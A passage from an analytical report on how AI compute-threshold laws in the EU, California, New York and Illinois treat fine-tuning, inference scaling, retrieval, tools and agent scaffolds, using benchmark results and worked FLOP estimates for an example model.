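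The rest of the text supports the opposite reading. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change the weights, and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering more things of the same kind. The phrase would not be redundant on this reading, since developers can also merge models or add new layers to them. The definition of "deploy" is stronger evidence. It covers making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which treats modification and combination with software as different activities. Connecting a model to a scaffold is much more naturally described as combining it with software.

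The narrower reading is probably right, but the broader one would hardly change the total, because the clause counts compute rather than improvement. Writing a scaffold takes almost no compute, so most of the added compute would come from testing it. Ten thousand test runs of the agent task would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the example model's training compute. The developer would need about 150 million test runs to raise the model's total from 9 × 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

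A regulator would have to go further and count customers' use of the finished agent as computing for the modification. A popular service might then pass 10^26, but whether the law applied would depend on how many people used it. This fits poorly with a clause about how a model "was trained". It also conflicts with one of the aims that California's legislators set for any update to the definitions, which is that developers should be able to tell before training or deployment whether the law will apply to them. The California Department of Technology has to consider this in its yearly reviews, the first of which is due by 1 January 2027.

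Scaffolds may matter more for models already above 10^26. A developer has to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, a duty that doesn't apply to models below the threshold. Large developers also have to explain how they decide what counts as a substantial modification, and a developer could treat a major new scaffold as one.

### When another company changes the model

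The state clause counts modifications that "the developer" applies, so if an unrelated company fine-tunes a model, the compute it uses doesn't count towards the original developer's total.

The second company's position is less clear. Suppose it takes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. The result appears to be a frontier model, because the two stages total 1.1 × 10^26. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the second company used only 2 × 10^25. On that reading, the frontier model has no frontier developer. A regulator could reply that the second company also used the original training by building on its results. Illinois's definition leaves out the words about what the person has used, which makes the regulator's reading a little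 easier to defend.

In the EU, the one-third test described earlier covers this situation. The test is only indicative, because the Commission is concerned with whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The limit is relative because a given amount of fine-tuning data takes more computation on a larger model, and the Commission didn't want to discourage people from modifying small ones.

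An unrelated company could fine-tune the example model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total compute used to train it to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Because the fine-tuning stays below the limit of 3 × 10^24, the company isn't a provider under the indicative test, although the Commission could still decide that the change was significant enough to make it one. The original developer doesn't have to count the fine-tuning compute unless the company was acting on the developer's behalf. If the original developer had done the same fine-tuning, the model would have crossed the threshold.

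If the company used 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP instead, it would become the provider of the modified model. It would presumably have to notify the Commission too, because the rule on reused weights would bring its total to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines explicitly state that a modified model has systemic risk only where the original already did.

Companies that don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it use a fallback limit. If the original model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Otherwise it is a third of 10^23, the level above which the Commission generally considers a language model to be general-purpose. For the example model, the fallback would cut the limit by a factor of 90, from 3 × 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^22. A developer that keeps its training compute secret could therefore make its customers more likely to become providers.

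When the original model doesn't have systemic risk, the one-third test also uses a narrower definition of training compute, which includes only computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. A company that modified the example model with private synthetic data could apparently leave out the compute used to generate that data, even though the developer of a new model would have to include it when checking against the 10^25 threshold.

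Adding a scaffold to a model can't meet the one-third test, because it uses no training compute. The Commission deals with this kind of work separately, as integrating a model into an AI system. The company that does the integration may become the provider of the system, while the original developer remains the provider of the model.

### The example model under each law

Suppose first that the developer of the example model adds a search tool, code execution and an agent loop, and sells the result in the EU. The model's total remains 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so it isn't presumed to have systemic risk, and the scaffold doesn't add the duties that come with that risk. The developer still has the basic duties of a general-purpose model provider, because the model is above the European Commission's indicative level of 10^23 FLOP. It must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that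 build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Only the last two duties apply if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence that meets the Commission's conditions. It may also have duties as the provider of an AI system, depending on what the agent is for.

If an unrelated company adds the same scaffold, the original developer's duties as model provider don't change. The second company may have duties for the AI system it puts on the market, but it doesn't become a model provider just by writing the scaffold.

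An exception applies to models that enter the EU indirectly. Suppose the developer supplies the model only outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU, including as part of other products. If another company then builds the model into an agent and sells the agent in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company would owe the basic duties even though it trained nothing. It wouldn't owe the systemic-risk duties on the basis of compute, because the model's total is below 10^25.

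The example model's compute is less than a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, so the model creates no duties under these acts for the developer or the unrelated company, whichever of them adds the scaffold. Even if another, larger model makes the developer a frontier developer, the requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports apply to its frontier models, not to this one. California and Illinois encourage but don't require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller foundation models.

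## Trading training compute for inference compute

None of the four laws counts the compute used to answer users' requests, so a developer can train a model with less compute and have it use more on each request. Whether the result matches a model with more training depends mostly on the task, and someone has to pay for the extra compute on every request.

### How more computation improves a fixed model

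A language model does about the same amount of computation for every token, whether the question is easy or hard. If it has to answer at once, all the computation has to fit into the few tokens of the answer. Long reasoning spreads it over more tokens. The model writes an intermediate result, the software adds it to the input, and later tokens can build on it. To multiply two six-digit numbers, for instance, the model can write out each partial product and then add them up. It can also drop a failed step and try something else.

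Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to make good use of long reasoning. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, calculated that 82% of the resulting gain on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, came from using more inference compute. The retrained model scored 6 percentage points higher with the same inference compute, and another 28 points higher when allowed to reason for up to 30 times as long.

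Another method is to run the model many times on the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, which use 100 times as much computation as one attempt.

Someone still has to find the correct answer among the hundred. Software can test a program by running it, and a proof checker can test a formal proof. Where no such check exists, developers usually take the most common answer or have a second model score the candidates. Taking the most common answer fails when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and 40% agree on the same wrong one, extra attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win.

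METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, quotes research in which the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew over four orders of magnitude. Voting and scoring models, which try to pick out the correct attempt, stopped benefiting from more attempts after several hundred. Returns diminish even with a checker. AlphaCode, an early programming model from DeepMind, solved almost none of its test problems in one attempt, over 15% with a thousand attempts and over 30% with a million.

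Repeated attempts can help less than a model's average success rate suggests, partly because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model averages 2% on a benchmark because it solves half the problems 4% of the time and the other half never. With a hundred attempts per problem, it would solve 49% of the benchmark, rather than the 87% expected if every problem had a 2% success rate. Even with a million attempts, it couldn't solve more than 50%.

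Search checks unfinished attempts and uses more compute on the most promising ones. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used a neural network to suggest likely good moves from a board position and estimate who would win. A search program tried the suggested moves, ran the network on the resulting positions, and spent more time on the lines with the best estimates. It ran the network thousands of times before choosing a move. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that the trained network was rated 3,055 without search, which is about professional level, and 5,185 with it. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s.

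A language model can search over the steps of a proof or a program in much the same way, as long as there is some method of telling good partial solutions from bad ones. This is easy when you can count how many tests in a test suite pass, but hard for a legal opinion or a business plan.

### The trade-off curve of 2023

In 2023, before the first reasoning models, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI tried to quantify how much extra inference compute these methods need to make up for a given reduction in training compute. They studied five techniques, including repeated sampling, search and step-by-step reasoning. For each, they examined which combinations of training compute and inference compute per task let a system reach the same score.

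Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats their rule of thumb that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. A developer could thus cut training compute tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. AlphaCode needed about 30 times more inference compute for a tenfold saving. Combining two techniques that work in different ways might save two or three orders of magnitude.

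For tasks where answers are easy to check and a failed attempt does no harm, Villalobos and Atkinson thought a system could make good use of a million times more inference compute, reducing training compute by a factor of a thousand. They expected few economically important tasks to qualify, but named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

At the ordinary rate, the example model, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, could match one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nine times the European threshold and just under the Californian one. At the rate for easily checked tasks, it could match one trained with 9 × 10^27 FLOP. These figures are rough because the curves came partly from game-playing programs and from language models that are now several generations old. Epoch AI also notes in a later article that extra compute of one kind can replace the other only within a limited span, often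 a few orders of magnitude.

### Measurements from reasoning models

During a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) repeated the exercise with current models in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. The analysis combines scores and output token counts from published benchmark runs with Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training compute. It groups the runs into bands by training compute and by output tokens, then averages the ten best scores in each combination of bands.

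More training compute gave a higher score at every token budget. Within each band, scores rose with more tokens and then levelled off. On a chart like the one from 2023, the curves of equal score are therefore roughly L-shaped. The vertical part marks the minimum training compute that no amount of inference can replace, and the horizontal part marks the minimum inference compute that even a heavily trained model needs.

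The main exchange rate comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The difference is a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, though Ruiloba Portilla gives it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. Both figures lie within the range from 2023, but the corrected one makes inference a somewhat better substitute for training.

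These token counts cover the whole benchmark, which has 198 questions according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. The models with less training therefore used about 8,100 tokens per question, and the others about 560. That fits OpenAI's chart of its gpt-oss models on this benchmark, where the axis runs from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens per question.

The exchange rate is uncertain, partly because each curve connects different models. A model with less training compute may owe part of its score to a later release date and better methods. The training figures for most closed models are also estimates. A score of 70% is no longer advanced, since Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. The data therefore show that a tenfold saving in training compute is possible at a middling level of performance, but not how much extra inference compute it would require at the frontier, or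 whether it is possible there.

### Two models from the same release

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, so a comparison between them isn't affected by differences in release date. The larger model took about nine times as much training compute (4.9 × 10^24 FLOP against 5.5 × 10^23), and both are below the European threshold. Users can set either model to low, medium or high reasoning effort.

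The larger model scored higher at every setting, but the benefit of extra reasoning varied widely between benchmarks. On SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, a tenfold increase in tokens raised the larger model's score 5.15 times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which simulates technical-support conversations, the smaller model gained more. Each of these rates was calculated from only two points, the low and high settings, so the exact ratios could easily change with more data.

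Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on the harder benchmarks. This is a problem for a developer who wants to stay below a threshold without losing capability, because extra inference is best at making up for missing training on tasks the smaller model can already do fairly well. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) derives a similar result mathematically from a simplified model of sampling and scoring. In that model, extra samples help more than extra training when the scoring is accurate and the task is easy enough, and their advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

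Evidence conflicts on whether a model with less training always needs more tokens. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Eliassi-Rad (2026) gave arithmetic and algorithmic problems of increasing size to the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the problems grew. Larger models solved bigger problems, with diminishing returns, but didn't use fewer tokens to do so.

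The similar token counts may be peculiar to this family, since all its members learnt from the same teacher's worked solutions and could have learnt to write answers of similar length. If the pattern holds more widely, a small model can solve any problem within its reach with less compute than a large one, because it uses about as many tokens and each token takes less compute.

### When the saving runs out

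A developer saves training compute once but uses extra inference compute on every request. The table treats the two groups of models in the GPQA comparison as if they were two single models, with an assumed 30 billion and 100 billion active weights. The rest of the table follows from the token counts and the 2N rule.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
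| Active weights (assumed) | 30 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens for all 198 questions | 1.6 million | 111,300 |
| Inference compute for all 198 questions | 9.6 × 10^16 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP |
| Inference compute per question | 4.8 × 10^14 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^14 FLOP |

The smaller model writes 14 times as many tokens but needs only 4.3 times as much computation, because each token passes through fewer weights. It uses 7.4 × 10^16 more FLOP for the whole set, or 3.7 × 10^14 more per question. Training the smaller model saved 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which the extra inference would use up after about 120 million runs of the full benchmark, or 24 billion single questions. The calculation also assumes that an operation costs the same in training and inference, that both models answer equally well, and that reading the question takes no computation.

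A service that handles 300 million such questions a day would use up the saving in about 80 days. After that, the larger model would have been cheaper, so a company with a popular product has a commercial reason to pay for more training and accept the legal duties it brings. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes the general point that a company can spread training compute over all later use, whereas inference costs eventually become too high for a system to be worth running.

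The smaller model compares much better on rare, high-stakes work. A task that took 50 million tokens would need about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, so the compute saved in training would cover three million such tasks. Few attackers or research groups have that many problems worth solving. Such runs are also inexpensive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports average costs from under $1 to nearly $100 per run for a set of cybersecurity challenges that allowed 1,000 iterations. At the earlier estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, the training saving is worth about $6.3 million, enough for 63,000 runs at $100 each.

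The break-even point matters only to someone who pays for both training and inference. A developer that publishes its weights keeps the whole saving on training, while the users pay for the tokens. Those users will also pay less over time because, as Epoch AI points out in a reply to Ord, the price of reaching a given capability falls quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running one standard set of benchmarks at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year, though the estimates vary widely.

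A developer who expects heavy inference can also spend the same training budget differently. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, modelled a system's error as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here E is the error that no amount of compute can remove, and the other terms shrink as the number of weights N, training tokens D and attempts k grow. The training budget limits 6ND and the inference budget limits 2Nk. A smaller N allows more training tokens and more attempts, so the best model is much smaller than the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per weight suggests.

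A developer could apply this advice to the example model without bringing it closer to the threshold. A model with 30 billion active weights, trained on 50 trillion tokens, also takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and it can make more than three attempts with the compute the 100-billion version uses for one. But the researchers counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, so the result assumes a reliable checker. They fitted the formula to 106 models with fewer than a billion weights each, so its forecasts for training runs near 10^25 FLOP extrapolate far beyond the data.

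### Ord's argument and the plateaus

In early 2025, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) made the best-known argument that inference scaling undermines compute thresholds. Its rule of thumb is that each order of magnitude of inference compute is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would therefore gain 2.8 orders of magnitude and perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The model's actual training compute is a tenth of the European threshold, but its effective training compute is far above the Californian one. Ord wrote that such scaling "threatens to break this entire approach" of regulating by compute threshold.

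The argument would still hold if someone used a very large multiple, as large as 100,000, only on a handful of important tasks rather than across a whole service. The break-even example favours the smaller model in the same situation.

Ord named plateaus as the main obstacle, because many techniques stop helping long before they reach such multiples. The October 2025 revision gives plateaus more weight. Ord writes that inference scaling "complicates" the use of thresholds, but that regulators needn't abandon them because heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference. The revision also mentions a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length and discusses using inference to produce training data, a form of distillation.

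Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the plateaus weaken Ord's argument about deployed models. The plateaus appeared in every half-year of releases, and the data contain no evidence that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can match one trained with 10^27 FLOP by reasoning for longer. That seems right for a single long answer to an exam question. But the analysis leaves out repeated sampling, the technique that replaces the most training compute per unit of inference compute on easily checked tasks. It also covers runs of only a few thousand tokens per question, far fewer than a determined user could generate.

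McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, went much further. They let frontier models use between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt and submit as many as 999 answers. The results varied sharply by subject:

- On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that the models answered without tools, going from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million raised the average score by about 12 percentage points.
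- On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, a budget hundreds of times larger than usual added 0.3 points.
- On a set of 71 cybersecurity tasks, where the models did have tools, all ten tested models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Feedback accounts for part of the difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when it didn't. Even the lower figure reflects generous scoring, because the researchers gave credit if any submitted answer was right. A user who doesn't know the solution can't pick it out so easily. In cybersecurity, the user can often tell which answer is right, because an attack on a test machine either works or fails.

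AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gain by how long the tasks would take a skilled human. When the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, the best current models went from completing two-hour cybersecurity tasks 80% of the time to completing tasks of about 14 hours at the same success rate, with both task lengths approximate.

The plateaus are real, but where they begin depends on the task and on how easily the system can check its own progress. The evidence against Ord's scenario is good for medical advice and exam questions but weakest for tasks such as finding software flaws, where a regulator would most like to rely on it.

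### Reasoning for longer than in training

Plateaus also depend on the model. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the two oldest models levelled off early while newer ones generally kept improving.

Tillman (2026) offers an explanation in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*. During reinforcement learning, a model practises with a maximum amount of computation per task, such as 100,000 tokens of reasoning. Early reasoning models probably couldn't use more than that well after training, and Tillman cites o1 and R1 as likely examples. Some recent models keep improving when users give them ten or a hundred times more, an ability Tillman calls "compute extrapolation".

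To exclude rare outliers, the precise definition uses N, the level of computation per task below which 99% of the training compute was spent. (Here, N does not mean the number of weights.) The test is whether performance keeps improving when computation per task exceeds N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement stops. The slope is the gain beyond N divided by the gain that the earlier trend predicted. If the trend predicted ten more points from a tenfold increase in computation and the model gained five, the slope is 0.5.

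This matters for the European count, which includes practice attempts. The example model is 10^24 FLOP below the threshold, which is enough for 1.25 million attempts of a million tokens each, counting both generation and training.

Without compute extrapolation, a developer who wants a model to reason usefully for a million tokens has to train it at about that length. With extrapolation, the developer could train on attempts of 100,000 tokens and let users run the model for longer. The same number of training attempts would then use a tenth as much of the margin below the threshold, and the longer reasoning would not count because it would take place after release.

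A safety test limited to the training length would also miss whatever the model can do beyond it. Tillman thinks laboratories began to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields, and expects it to work best where progress is easy to recognise, as in mathematics and cybersecurity. Outsiders can't measure it directly because developers don't publish how much computation each training task used. The long curves from McFadyen and colleagues are consistent with such extrapolation, but they come from frontier models by OpenAI and Anthropic, so they don't show how far a model trained below 10^25 FLOP can go past its training length.

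## Retrieval, tools and agent scaffolds around a smaller model

A model that reasons for longer still has only its weights and input to work from. Retrieval, tools and scaffolds give it access to stored documents, ordinary programs and a record of earlier attempts. These methods add little or nothing to the training compute that the law counts, so their value to a developer below a threshold depends on how much training they can replace.

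### Putting the gains on one scale

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Researchers add a technique to a model trained with compute C and measure the new score, then estimate C′, the training compute a plain model of the same family would need to reach that score. The gain is C′/C, so a technique with a gain of 5 improves the score as much as a fivefold increase in training compute.

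The researchers used published results for fourteen techniques and ran no experiments of their own. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. The range of 5 to 20 cited by Hooker and by Heim and Koessler comes from this study, but 20 isn't an upper limit. Many of the figures are lower bounds, because the published results showed only that a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it.

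Four of the techniques add retrieval, tools or a scaffold:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from a store of text | Over 43 on one text-prediction test, lower on others | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
| WebGPT, a model with a web browser | Over 13 on long-form questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
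| Toolformer, a model with five simple tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions | Over 10 on programming problems | None | About 80 times |

Taken at face value, a gain of 5 would make the example model, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, as capable as a plain model trained with 4.5 × 10^25. A gain of 20 would make it as capable as one trained with 1.8 × 10^26, which is above the Californian threshold. Even at 3.3%, the extra training would add only 3 × 10^23 FLOP, bringing the total to 9.3 × 10^24, still below the European threshold.

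However, the two models would be equal only on the benchmark in question, because more training improves a model at nearly everything, while a calculator improves it at arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues also have little confidence in any single estimate, and they give none for many agents. The scale works worst for the scaffolds that most change what a model can do, because the model alone has no score to compare with. For example, a bare language model can't operate laboratory equipment at all.

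### Retrieval

Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) built an early large-scale retrieval system called RETRO, described in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*. They cut a huge collection of text into chunks of 64 tokens and used a small language model to turn each chunk into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The system stored those numbers with the chunk and the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document.

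When RETRO generates text, it converts its latest 64 tokens into numbers in the same way and looks up the stored chunks whose numbers are closest. Searching two trillion tokens takes about 10 milliseconds. A small encoder network processes the matching chunks and their continuations, and the main model uses the result to predict its next 64 tokens. The continuations help because passages with similar beginnings often continue similarly. Most current products instead use the simpler method of pasting the retrieved text into the model's input.

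RETRO, with about 7 billion weights, predicted text in the Pile, a large and varied collection, about as well as GPT-3, which had 25 times as many. The difference in training compute was smaller, at about 17 times. RETRO trained on 420 billion tokens, which comes to 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP under the 6ND formula, leaving out the retrieval parts. Davidson and colleagues put GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

The retrieval store can also grow after training ends. RETRO retrieved from 600 billion tokens during training. For testing, the researchers enlarged the store to 1.75 trillion tokens, and a larger store improved the model's predictions without changing its weights.

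How much retrieval helps depends on what is in the store. When the researchers added retrieval to models they had already trained, the smallest one, with 172 million weights, beat a plain model 43 times its size at predicting Wikipedia articles. On general web text, the gain was equivalent to making the model 8 to 17 times larger. On two other data sets, there was almost no gain. This is probably because encyclopaedia articles repeat facts found elsewhere in the store, while other kinds of text have fewer close matches.

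WebGPT replaced the fixed store with a web browser. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models on records of people looking up answers and trained a scoring model to choose among several candidate answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, this improved a model with 760 million weights more than scaling up to 175 billion weights did. Davidson and colleagues derive a compute-equivalent gain of over 220 from that result, although some of the gain comes from choosing among answers rather than from the browser.

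Retrieval fails when the search returns the wrong text, because a model that can't tell a misleading passage from a relevant one will use both. RETRO's predictions improved as it retrieved more chunks, up to 40, and then got worse, perhaps because the later matches were poor.

Retrieval can also inflate a system's test scores, because the store may contain the test itself. Borgeaud and colleagues removed close copies of test documents from the training data and measured the longest string of tokens that each test chunk shared with its nearest matches there. They concluded that RETRO's advantage came partly from copying and partly from more general use of the text. Copying matters less to a regulator than to a researcher, because a system that finds existing instructions in a document is as useful to someone who wants them as one that memorised them. A system cannot, however, copy a solution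 to a problem that nobody has solved before.

### Tools

Tools take over computation that a language model does slowly or badly. The example model spends 2 × 10^11 FLOP on each token, so writing out a long multiplication in 100 tokens takes 2 × 10^13 FLOP and may still give the wrong answer. A processor computes the product correctly in one operation. The model then only has to identify when it needs to multiply and call the calculator.

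Toolformer, a model of about 6.7 billion weights, was fine-tuned to insert calls to five tools into its text: a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. It outperformed GPT-3, which had taken 20 times as much training compute, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. It showed no significant improvement on translation, despite having a translator.

Code execution is more flexible, because the model can write whatever tool it needs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of video-game-like puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and even the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played when it could run code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote ordinary software to do the searching. One program found routes, another handled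 combat, a third predicted where the patrols would go, and a fourth compared those predictions with what happened on the screen.

ARC Prize treats results of this kind as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter. That is a fair objection to comparing the score with a human one, but it doesn't make the system less capable.

Adding tools to a scaffold doesn't always help. In June 2026, the leading entry in ARC Prize's contest for open-source ARC-AGI-3 systems was The Duck, by Tufa Labs. It ran Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, in a loop that let the model write and execute Python. ARC Prize reports that the system did worse with the team's hand-crafted tools than when the model improvised.

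Davidson and colleagues note that many techniques, including Toolformer's, start to work only once a model is large enough. This may rule out tool use for very small models, but the example model used about 600 times as much training compute as the model Toolformer was built on.

### Planning and memory in a scaffold

A scaffold handles some of the planning and memory that a model would otherwise have to manage within a single answer. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes such a system for ARC-AGI-3. It runs an open model with 176 billion weights, compressed to fit on one graphics card, with no internet access and a nine-hour limit.

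Suppose the game shows a grid with a few coloured blocks. One pass through the loop might go like this:

1. **Plan.** The scaffold gives the model the current screen and the agent's files. The model writes down a guess, such as "red blocks open doors", and a short series of moves to test it.
2. **Act.** The scaffold carries out the moves in the game.
3. **Observe.** The new screens go into the model's input. Nothing opened when the player touched a red block.
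4. **Record.** The model adds the failed guess to a file of ruled-out ideas. Confirmed rules and useful scripts go into files too.
5. **Retry.** The next guess starts from those files, so the agent is less likely to test red blocks again.

The files matter because a long game produces more text than fits in the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can take in at once. Without them, the agent would lose early discoveries as the scaffold dropped old messages to make room.

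The system scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. The score can't be credited to the loop alone. One of the two submissions Frieder selected for the contest switched after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning, and Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design, inference and training.

Saved scripts are a simple form of stored skill. Davidson and colleagues describe an earlier and more elaborate version, Voyager, a 2023 agent for the building game Minecraft. Whenever Voyager wrote code that performed an action successfully, it saved the code in a library, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Later programs could call the saved ones, so a complicated skill took only a few lines that combined simpler skills.

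Some other scaffolds run several instances of a model on the same problem in parallel. In Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-2, an older set of static puzzles, independent agents write and test solutions in separate workspaces, and another agent then inspects and revises the results. Others divide the work among instances. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can hand parts of a task to subagents.

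LATS, from the table of compute-equivalent gains, combines several of these ideas. It tries out actions such as running a draft program, scores the results, reflects on failures and searches further from the most promising point. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5. Critics of compute thresholds worry about this outcome, but GPT-4 had no scaffold in the comparison.

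### The same model in two scaffolds

To measure what a scaffold contributes, a tester has to keep the model fixed and change only the software around it, which many published comparisons don't do. In December 2025, for example, ARC Prize reported that a scaffold by the company Poetiq, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 at $30 per task, while the best commercial model without a scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20. The gap between these scores reflects the difference in models as well as the scaffold.

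ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 are much cleaner because they used the same model and the same hidden games with two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses older material in long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

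| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

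The adapter made more difference than reasoning effort did. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, the model scored 34 points higher than it did in the standard harness at maximum effort, and the run cost less. Many scaffolds use extra inference to improve results, as LATS did, but here better memory reduced the inference needed. On the games that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens, presumably because the model didn't have to keep relearning the rules.

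Newer models also scored higher with the adapter than in the standard harness. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness, according to *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the contest's results (Faisal, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively.

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which setup is the proper test. In July, OpenAI complained about the low score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the reasoning and condensing old context tripled the score. ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for every company to keep the comparison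 fair, but it now publishes both kinds of result.

The adapted score is more relevant to compute thresholds because people use models with whatever software works best. Caparelli Piochi warns that single-call tests miss behaviour that emerges when reasoning, tools and retrieval work together. Judging by the ARC-AGI-3 results, a tester with the wrong harness could also have missed more than a third of what GPT-6 Astra could do.

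These results are weaker evidence that a scaffold can replace training. The adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, so part of the gap probably reflects performance the model loses under the standard harness. Astra is also a frontier model, and a smaller one might have less useful reasoning to preserve. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real-world work. A gap of 37 percentage points also can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain without knowing how scores rise with training compute in the same model family.

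### Can training absorb a scaffold?

If a scaffold only brings out habits that a model could learn, a developer could train those habits into the weights and drop the scaffold. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They put a model in a harness, recorded everything the model and harness did, and trained a student model of the same size on the records. The student then had to solve new problems without the harness.

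They began with tiny models of about 680,000 weights, which they could train from scratch many times. One task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. One of the harnesses, called VGB, let the model propose a move and then estimated the chance of still solving the puzzle. If V is that chance before the move and V′ the chance afterwards, the harness takes the move back with a probability of about

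1 − V′/V

A move that cuts the chance from 80% to 20% therefore has a 75% probability of being undone. Another harness used A*, a standard search method that keeps a list of positions and always explores the one with the lowest estimated total number of moves. The model narrowed the search to the two most promising moves at each position.

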